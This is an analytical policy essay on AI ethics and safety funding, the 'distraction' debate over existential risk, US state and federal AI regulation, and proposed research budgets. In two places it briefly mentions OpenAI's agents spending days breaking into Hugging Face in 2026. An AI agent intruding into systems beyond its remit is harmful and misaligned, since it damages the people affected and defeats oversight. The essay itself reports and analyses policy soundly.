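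The argument depends on distinguishing three ways a government can respond to a technology. It can leave the technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban its use. Companies support the first two and resist the third. Research on making a face-recognition system equally accurate for everyone belongs with the second response, and can make restrictions or a ban seem unnecessary. This use of ethics to avoid regulation is often called ethics washing.

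Ochigame's evidence is strongest on what companies wanted and how closely some academic recommendations matched it, but the word "invention" goes too far. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential paper on bias in computer systems in 1996, long before companies took an interest. At the same Media Lab, which depends heavily on corporate members, Joy Buolamwini showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The research began as a study of accuracy, but campaigners used it to demand bans, and in 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of face recognition to American police.

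A European Commission expert group on AI is a clearer case of dilution. Its 52 members included few ethicists and many people from industry. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group's final guidelines of April 2019 called them "critical concerns" instead, and Metzinger described the result as ethics washing. Outsiders can compare the draft with the published text, which is rarely possible with a research grant. Despite the softer guidelines, the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, though it does not cover military systems.

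### Effects on the choice of topic

Many academics who study AI have taken company money. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), looked up the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Just over half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, as had 58 percent of those working on AI ethics. The study covers four rich universities with close ties to industry, so the share elsewhere may be lower. It also did not test whether the money affected their research.

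*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) comes closer to measuring the effect of company money on research topics. It used software to classify the subjects of AI papers on a large preprint site, and found that papers by company researchers covered a narrower range than those by academics. The company papers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and dealt less with AI's social and ethical implications. However, the company researchers were mostly employees, who have less freedom than an academic with a grant. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 percent explained how the work met a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. Companies' links to such papers had grown over the decade, but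 academics also wrote many of them, so company money can't be the only reason for these omissions.

Medicine has a longer record of industry-sponsored research. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects the research agenda and found that companies steered research towards products and activities they could sell.

Anthropic's fund shows how a company can shape a research agenda without interfering with the results. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) names five priorities: how employers introduce AI, retraining, income support, ways for workers to share in AI's profits, and public investment. Many of the ideas come from a policy framework the company had published the month before. None of the priorities covers whether companies should slow the release of systems that replace workers. But the agenda also invites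 research on taxes on computing power and corporate profits, which Anthropic would have to pay, and is open to proposals outside the list, so it isn't simply self-serving.

The size of the grants also limits who can apply. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million and will not directly fund anything below $1 million, so $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 projects of the usual size. Its earlier programme offered $10,000 to $50,000 for studies due to report within six months, but Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage. Large trials can answer questions that small ones cannot, but the change excludes scholars whose institutions lack the staff to run them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects that would test, challenge or build on its own policy paper from April, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*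 (2026).

### Effects on conclusions

In medicine too, funding is associated with different conclusions. A review of 75 studies by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that research on drugs and medical devices was about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion when the manufacturer had sponsored it. None of the AI studies above compares funded and unfunded researchers who answered the same question. That comparison would be harder in AI governance, because an essay has no agreed outcome like a patient's recovery. Funders also choose people whose views they already find convincing, so if Coefficient's grantees worry about extinction more than other researchers do, that may be why they received the money.

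In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, published a list of 329 research papers on policy questions important to Google, by authors the company had funded directly or indirectly. Many of the authors had not disclosed the funding. Google called the report misleading and pointed out that the group took money from Oracle, Google's opponent in a long court case. Both sides' complaints were reasonable, but a list of funded papers can't show what the authors would have written without the money.

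Most cases where a funder apparently punished a conclusion involve people on its payroll or in an organisation that depended on it. In August 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn's team of monopoly researchers, weeks after Lynn had praised a European fine on Google. Google and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. New America said the problem was Lynn's conduct towards colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. In December 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. The paper came out anyway in 2021, but Google's staff had learned that they could lose their jobs over such a paper. Gebru then founded the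 Distributed AI Research Institute with foundation money, and it was among Humanity AI's first grantees.

Researchers with outside grants have opposed their funders more safely. Musk paid for the first large grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, which gave his company xAI a D in its summer 2025 safety index. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy had funded to track AI progress, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, nearly the opposite of what most safety donors want. The funder did not drop Epoch, and in 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended another $68 million for it over three years, more than double the support of the previous four. This is a fairly good sign that the funder tolerates disagreement, although the people who disagreed had left by then.

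Independent money also makes some investigations possible. After OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, for which Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood could afford to displease OpenAI, at least financially. A sceptic could answer that Redwood's main funder has personal ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, so a finding against Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence.

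Some companies now include terms in their grants that protect researchers' conclusions. In November 2026 OpenAI gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children, whose teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's community grants may use any company's AI tools or none, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Terms like the research network's let researchers publish unfavorable findings about chatbots and children, but researchers who want to study a subject that no funder has chosen still have to find money elsewhere.

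## Whether talk of future AI displaces rules for AI in use

Most private money for AI safety and ethics goes to work on catastrophic risks, but governments can still regulate the AI that people already use. There is little evidence that warnings of a future catastrophe have made the public care less about present harms or stopped legislatures from passing laws against those harms. The warnings have influenced what a fast-growing group of researchers measures and which dangers AI companies' own safety rules cover. The politicians and investors who have tried hardest to block AI laws have mostly based their case on whether the United States will win or lose a race for AI, rather than on the risk of catastrophe.

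### Three experiments on public attention

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. A reply to the editorial, *Big bang, low bar*, notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street even before the Bletchley summit.

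If the editorial was right, people who read about an AI catastrophe should worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

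The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Experiment (2024) | Capability, 5-point scale | Likelihood, 10-point scale | Impact, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 people in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
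| May, 3,000 people in the US and UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June, 4,800 people in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Some differences will appear by chance in so many tests, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After that adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, just misses the usual threshold, and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it.

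This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a frightening story makes readers forget about bias. But participants saw five headlines once, and years of news coverage might have a larger effect. They could also rate every risk as serious without having to choose among them. Legislatures have limited time in session and agencies have limited staff, so both can neglect a problem that most voters still worry about.

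Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on subjects the public ranks low. Surveys in five countries that year found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. When the researchers tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers want public pressure for AI regulation, partly because they take extinction seriously, so they had no reason to play down that message. If talk of existential risk has displaced other concerns about AI, it has probably done so among officials, funders and experts, whom a survey of the public does not reach.

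AI has since become a more important public issue. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 US elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The visibility gap

The best-known claim about institutions comes from Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, they describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the findings into 14 categories of harm to individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. They argue that the Bletchley summit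 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a parallel set of talks among rich democracies, instead gave priority to catastrophes and to narrow technical ideas of safety.

The review supports only half of this comparison. It shows that research on present harms was plentiful, but it did not analyse official documents in the same way, and the newest paper it included dates from October 2023, the month before Bletchley. Its account of the two sets of talks may well be right, but it rests on its authors' and other critics' reading of them.

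Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and kept a share of roughly 5 to 7 percent. Ethics research therefore did not shrink as safety research grew, although safety research may have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on ethics.

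Most of the safety research was not about distant futures either. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, biological risk or tests for dangerous capabilities.

The two fields do differ in whom they study. Eleven percent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. About 1 percent of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 10 percent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that part of this contrast comes from the definitions, which put most work on bias under ethics. Even so, a government that recruits its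 experts from the safety field will mostly get people who know how to test a model but have less experience studying the people it affects.

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), ethics researchers had already complained that alignment researchers were better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some alignment researchers denied any imbalance of resources. The 2026 spending figures make that denial hard to maintain, though they don't show that the money spent on safety would otherwise have gone to ethics.

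AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would lead a company to add safeguards or halt a release, have a similar gap. Most cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva finds that most have no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do address it. A company could fairly justify concentrating on weapons by pointing out that existing law already bans discrimination in hiring and housing, while few laws deal with a model that helps to make a weapon. But this assumes that somebody else is enforcing the discrimination laws against AI.

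### Deep hype and criti-hype

Attention to future AI has lasted unusually long for a promised technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) attributes this to "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at no fixed date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. Ordinary hype is about a particular breakthrough or product and fades when it disappoints. The main example of deep hype is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

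Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four are about the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The rest concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters revise their earlier claims. For instance, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profit, which is not a measure of intelligence. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hopes and warnings both make AGI look inevitable and make bias, environmental damage and job losses lower priorities.

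This is a theoretical paper based on what AI leaders have said, so it can't show that any regulator dropped a case or a rule. Its description of AGI as almost entirely speculative has also become much less plausible as AI models have progressed. Some of the forecasts it quotes do have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2025 his colleague Demis Hassabis said that it would begin to happen in 2030. If there is still no AGI in 2035, that would count against both forecasts.

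Critics can also feed hype. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but presents the result as a nightmare. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes what looks like an example in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Shoshana Zuboff warned that targeted advertising and recommendation algorithms would turn people into puppets, but research has found that the advertising has modest effects, if any. Zuboff was writing about technology already in use, so this kind of exaggeration is not confined to people who worry about extinction.

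### The distraction argument, step by step

Hype about AGI could be widespread without holding back regulation. To show what would have to happen for it to do so, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. The second premise is that these effects would distract people from present harms. The conclusion is that the talk does distract them.

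They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and frightened people. Executives are prominent in the debate about AI, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in the debates about their industries while playing risks down. Google quickly withdrew an image generator in 2024 when it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies still care about embarrassment over present failures. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

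Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk of AI can draw attention to others. They think it natural for an international summit to concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. But they accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce discrimination, but someone who fears a loss of control might see no use in it. They find the argument "largely unsupported" overall.

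Their answer on causes is persuasive, especially about investment. Later events have weakened their evidence on politicians. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk the following year, and by 2026 one of the leading AI bills in Congress was also about frontier models. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Failing to find evidence of distraction also doesn't show that there was none. Showing that would require comparing similar governments that differed in how much they had heard about extinction, and nobody seems to have done so.

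### The race as an argument against state laws

An imagined future can also serve directly as a reason not to regulate. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such deaths "a form of murder". Nordmann had already criticised the same argument when it was made about ageing research.

In Washington the more common argument is that America must win a race. It has featured in repeated attempts at federal pre-emption, the legal rule by which US federal law overrides state law:

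| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order setting up a task force to sue states and threatening some of their broadband money | In force, but no court had accepted that it overrides state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress to override burdensome state laws | Congress had not enacted it |
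| July 2026 | A draft Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI developers | Its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

Most of these details come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that by March 2026 Republicans had twice failed to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation and were hoping to add it to a package on children's online safety.

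The White House's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by promising "dominance across many domains". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that 50 sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Neither explains what winning would mean. It might mean selling more AI products, having better weapons or building superintelligence first. This vagueness helps opponents of regulation, because nobody can say when the race will be over and rules can be introduced.

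But much of the case for pre-emption rests on present burdens rather than predictions about future AI. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complained of state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also thought small companies would suffer most from inconsistent rules. The CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is more speculative, since nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

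The proposals also became less of a threat to rules on present harms. The 2025 ban targeted state AI laws in general. The White House's March 2026 framework said that states should not regulate AI development, but would let them keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. In June a House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, but left states free to regulate its use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). State rules on frontier risk would therefore have been among the main laws frozen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of catastrophe protects companies from rules about bias.

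That draft's definition of catastrophic risk also left out some people whom AI could harm. It covered only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI acting without human oversight. A hiring system that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants would not qualify. The strict new federal duties would not have addressed that kind of harm, although states could still have made rules for such a system.

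Colorado provides the best evidence that pressure from Washington weakened a rule. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the Act in court. Before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is unclear how much the race contributed to this change. Businesses in Colorado had objected to the Act's cost from the start, and the December order also objected to what state laws do now, on the grounds that they might distort AI's "truthful outputs".

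Alarm about frontier models has pushed the same administration towards more oversight. After Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June the president signed an order on the security of advanced AI, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as part of an effort to keep America ahead.

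### What legislatures have enacted

If talk of future AI were crowding out rules for AI in use, few such rules should have passed since 2023. In fact there have been many. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That total does not show how many dealt with which risks, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes a surge of state legislation on discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. Some prominent laws can be sorted by their main subject:

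| Law | Main provisions | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law, in force since 2026 | Public agencies and health providers must disclose their use of AI; developers may not build AI that encourages suicide or crime | Present harms |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people | Present harms |
| Colorado's replacement AI Act, 2026 | Notices, in place of the stricter duties of 2024 | Present harms |
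| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Websites must remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes | Present harms |
| California SB 53, 2025 | The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Frontier risks |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar duties for the largest developers | Frontier risks |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, rules for high-risk uses and extra duties for the most capable models | Both |

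The provisions of the Texas law come from AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The list is a selection. It does not show how strong each law is, and a notice requirement is much easier to comply with than a required test for discrimination. It also does not show whether anyone enforces the laws.

Silva cites the California and New York laws as signs that policy has moved from public harms to catastrophes. Those laws do address catastrophic risk specifically, but two weeks after Newsom signed California's, SB 53, he also signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots, especially children. The EU put both kinds of rule into one act. On this evidence, legislatures that take an interest in AI tend to regulate several of its risks, and talk of existential risk may even have helped by making AI seem to need laws. Britain discussed catastrophe as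 much as any country but has passed no frontier AI law, so it is hard to argue that frontier rules displaced others there.

Some lawmakers would split AI regulation between the states and the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said at the December debate that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handled catastrophes that cross state lines. He objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he has not waited for Congress to deal with frontier risk. His own bill, which failed, would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

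### Lazar's case for looking ahead

Lazar thinks people have little choice about anticipating AI's effects. If a technology can do serious harm before anyone has worked out a remedy, its designers need to know about the harm in advance. He argues that anticipatory ethics is especially useful under four conditions:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. There may be little time between a discovery and its use throughout society.
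3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some way of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar considers the first and third plainly true of AI. The second is more contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that turning research into products people use takes time, which would leave more room to wait and see. Lazar replies that a software update can deliver a new model to billions of people, and that many companies have already built products ready to use one. On the fourth, he contrasts AI with nanotechnology and cloning, where ethicists could advise on whether to go ahead but could do little to change the technology itself. This is a little unfair to nanotechnology, since the Arizona centre's visitors did help scientists adjust their experiments. And it is mainly the company training an AI model that has the power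 to change it, and that company may not listen to ethicists.

His method is meant to avoid the mistake Nordmann described, of letting an "if" turn into a "then". An ethicist supposes that AI gains a certain ability, and asks what hazards and opportunities this would create in a society with today's laws and markets. For example, if AI agents could reliably carry out long tasks for their users, agents running on the few large platforms that dominate the digital economy would probably concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can use this analysis to see where to intervene, though it doesn't predict that such agents will succeed or that the platforms will win.

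The supposition has to fall within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, the range of futures people can reasonably understand from what they know about today's AI and institutions. Looking beyond it is "probably, in general, a bad strategy", he writes, because the results seldom recommend a specific action and better evidence later makes most of them redundant. He compares predicting a world of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie.

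Yet Lazar suspects that even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, is within the horizon. He reasons that it will probably resemble present systems, and that the companies now at the frontier will probably build it in a world much like today's. The last assumption is the weakest, because if AI changes society in stages, the most powerful systems will arrive in a society that earlier ones have already altered. Lazar admits that it is harder here to hold everything else constant. The safest approach he suggests is to examine the futures that companies say they want. For instance, a laboratory that promises safe superintelligence should be able to explain how the public would control it. This is close to the vision assessment Nordmann recommended.

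Lazar rejects the charge of distraction as "wrong on every level". He makes a better point when he says that pure argument can't settle the matter, because whether one cause takes attention from another is a question of fact. He also cites algorithmic discrimination as a case where anticipation worked. He says the harm has been smaller than the early literature led people to fear because researchers exposed the danger and campaigned against the worst systems. That may be right, and it is supported by the fact that several companies stopped selling face recognition to the police. But he makes no comparison that could rule out the possibility that the researchers overestimated the danger.

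### Forecasts and outcomes

Many abilities that sounded speculative a few years ago now exist. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 AI systems were very good at a few narrow tasks, and that many people thought real competence in language, art, music or common sense would require AGI. By 2025, general-purpose models had acquired much of that competence. AI agents now carry out long tasks on computers and can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which would have seemed far-fetched in an ethics seminar ten years earlier.

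Forecasts of how such abilities would affect society have been less accurate. People feared that social media would inevitably limit its users to like-minded opinion, and that AI-generated content would severely disrupt the 2024 elections. Lazar cites research that found both fears exaggerated. AI has not caused mass unemployment, no epidemic from a pathogen designed with AI has been reported, and people have not lost control of AI systems. Precautions may have helped in some of these cases. In others, forecasters seem to have assumed that because a technology could have an effect, it would, regardless of how voters, companies and governments responded.

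Sceptics have made mistaken forecasts too. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that after 60 years none of the preconditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared, such as AI that improves itself or strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. Job losses and the concentration of power, it said, were already enormous. It predicted that the AI boom would end in a crash that would expose the hype. Within a year, Anthropic had held its record share offering, and Britain's AI institute had warned the prime minister that self-improving AI was much closer. In Congress, the new version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement.

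None of this proves that a catastrophe is likely. A model can break into a computer system during a task without having a long-term plan, and AI that speeds up research is still some way from doing it without researchers. But the paper argued that readers should become more sceptical because the warning signs were missing. By the same reasoning, they should become less sceptical now that some of those signs have begun to appear.

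## Proposals for a funding programme for frontier AI

Proposals to fund research on frontier AI's effects range from copying the genome project's ethics programme to spending a third of all AI research money on safety and ethics. Besides money, a programme would need people able to do the work, access to models that companies keep private, and someone in government with a duty to read the results.

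### Four proposals

Alondra Nelson's column *An ELSI for AI* appeared in *Science* in 2025. Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham lists its four principles in Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*: ethics research should be part of the technical work, its funding should last, communities should take part, and researchers should gather rigorous evidence. Nelson's examples were harms that were already occurring, including misguided therapy chatbots and wrongful arrests after face recognition.

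Nelson doesn't expect such a programme to prevent every harm. In an Oxford podcast, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she recalled the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. Years of ethical debate had not stopped him, but they had prepared experts around the world to say almost at once that he had done wrong. By contrast, when a young person dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, people still argue about whether the chatbot is to blame.

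The comparison is too favourable to the genome programme. Nobody doubted what the scientist had done, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged his ethics approval, which is misconduct in any field. Whether a chatbot contributed to a death, however, is partly a question of fact that earlier ethical debate could not have settled. Even *Invigorating ELSI* (2025), which proposes ways to strengthen the genome programme, says that the programme's effect on policy "remains controversial" after 35 years.

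Nerlich likes the proposal but sees three obstacles to copying the genome model: private companies control AI, they develop it fast, and they make many of the important choices in mathematics that few outsiders can follow. She suggests asking the public to choose between aims, such as the highest overall accuracy or fairness across groups, and training specialists to translate between the public and the engineers. That seems workable, since citizens can say what they want from a system without understanding how engineers train it, but they would have no way to check that the company had done as they asked.

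Private control is the bigger obstacle, because NIH's power over geneticists came from paying for their research, whereas AI companies pay for most of their own. Nelson accepts that genomics in the 1990s was less commercial than AI is now, and that its scientists felt more responsible for explaining their work than AI scientists do. She argues that companies still have a reason to listen, because people are slow to adopt products they distrust. But this gives companies a reason to look trustworthy, which they can also do through advertising.

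Nelson has run a large public consultation on AI herself. She spent about a year at the White House preparing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Her team published an article with an email address for comments, held online workshops and kept two hours free every Tuesday for anyone who wanted to talk, including rabbis and high school students. They received fewer emails than they had expected. Nelson says schools still teach the document, but its principles were not binding on any agency or company. Policymakers were similarly free to ignore the Arizona centre's citizens' forum.

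David Guston's plan for one or two research centres per technology would also cover AI. In their 2024 response to NSF, Guston and Daemmrich say that AI needs the most attention but should not take it away from synthetic biology or geoengineering. Each centre could cover foresight, public engagement and work with laboratories, or three linked centres could each cover one of these. NSF could begin with a workshop or planning grant for each technology. The two nanotechnology centres together cost a little over $2 million a year. At that rate, two centres for each of the ten technology areas in the CHIPS and Science Act would cost about $23 million a year, the same as NIH's genome ethics programme in 2021.

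Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the largest proposal a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. The work they want funded is mainly technical, such as understanding what happens inside models and testing them for dangerous abilities, but it also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. They justify the one-third share as comparable to spending on AI's capabilities and do not estimate what the work would cost. Insurance Journal reported that some companies objected to the paper's wider demands for regulation because of compliance costs and legal liability.

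The most modest proposal is a House bill that Representative Kevin Kiley introduced in December 2025, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025). It would have the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, set up grants for safe AI. The academy would consult the public on guiding principles and, within a year, send Congress a budget, a timeline and a way of judging whether grantees had delivered what they promised. The bill provides no money, and it assigns these duties to the academy's "Director", although the academy's head is a president. Kiley had introduced a nearly identical bill in 2023, which did not advance, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on the new one beyond its referral to a committee.

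### What 1, 5 and 33 percent would buy

Anthropic's accounts can be used to convert these percentages into dollar amounts. A chart published with Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a lower figure of at least $5.93 billion, which covers only the computing used for training, research and the company's own purposes.

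| Share | Of $9.74 billion (all research and development) | Of $5.93 billion (computing only) | First amount as a multiple of NIH's genome ethics spending in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $97 million | $59 million | 4 |
| 5% | $487 million | $297 million | 21 |
| 33% | $3.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 140 |

These amounts are for six months, while the NIH figure is for a full year. One percent of Anthropic's research budget for half a year is more than the roughly $76 million, not adjusted for inflation, that NIH and the Energy Department spent on genome ethics up to 1999. At the same rate of spending, 33 percent of the research budget for a full year would be about $6.4 billion, three and a half times what all 13 funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

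The effect of a percentage requirement depends on what counts towards it. NIH's 5 percent paid for research on ethics, law and society, whereas the one-third proposal includes technical work that AI companies already do. Anthropic said that it used 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A law requiring 5 percent for "safety" might therefore change nothing at Anthropic, while 5 percent for outside research on AI's social effects would be far larger than the genome programme. The company's draft prospectus did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, so outsiders would struggle to check compliance with either rule.

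A funder would also have to find enough researchers. If each costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, 1 percent of Anthropic's annual research budget would pay for about 780 people, 5 percent for 3,900 and 33 percent for nearly 26,000. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, including its governance. His estimate excludes most scholars of AI ethics, and the field has grown since, but a third of Anthropic's research budget would still pay for far more people than are trained to do the work.

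The field could absorb some additional funding. Britain's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. Giving all 800 its usual maximum of £1 million would cost roughly 5 percent of Anthropic's annual research budget, although many of the applications were presumably not good enough to fund. A programme that grew too quickly would probably end up paying mostly for technical work, whatever its founders intended, because technical researchers can spend large sums on computing without hiring anyone, unlike lawyers and sociologists.

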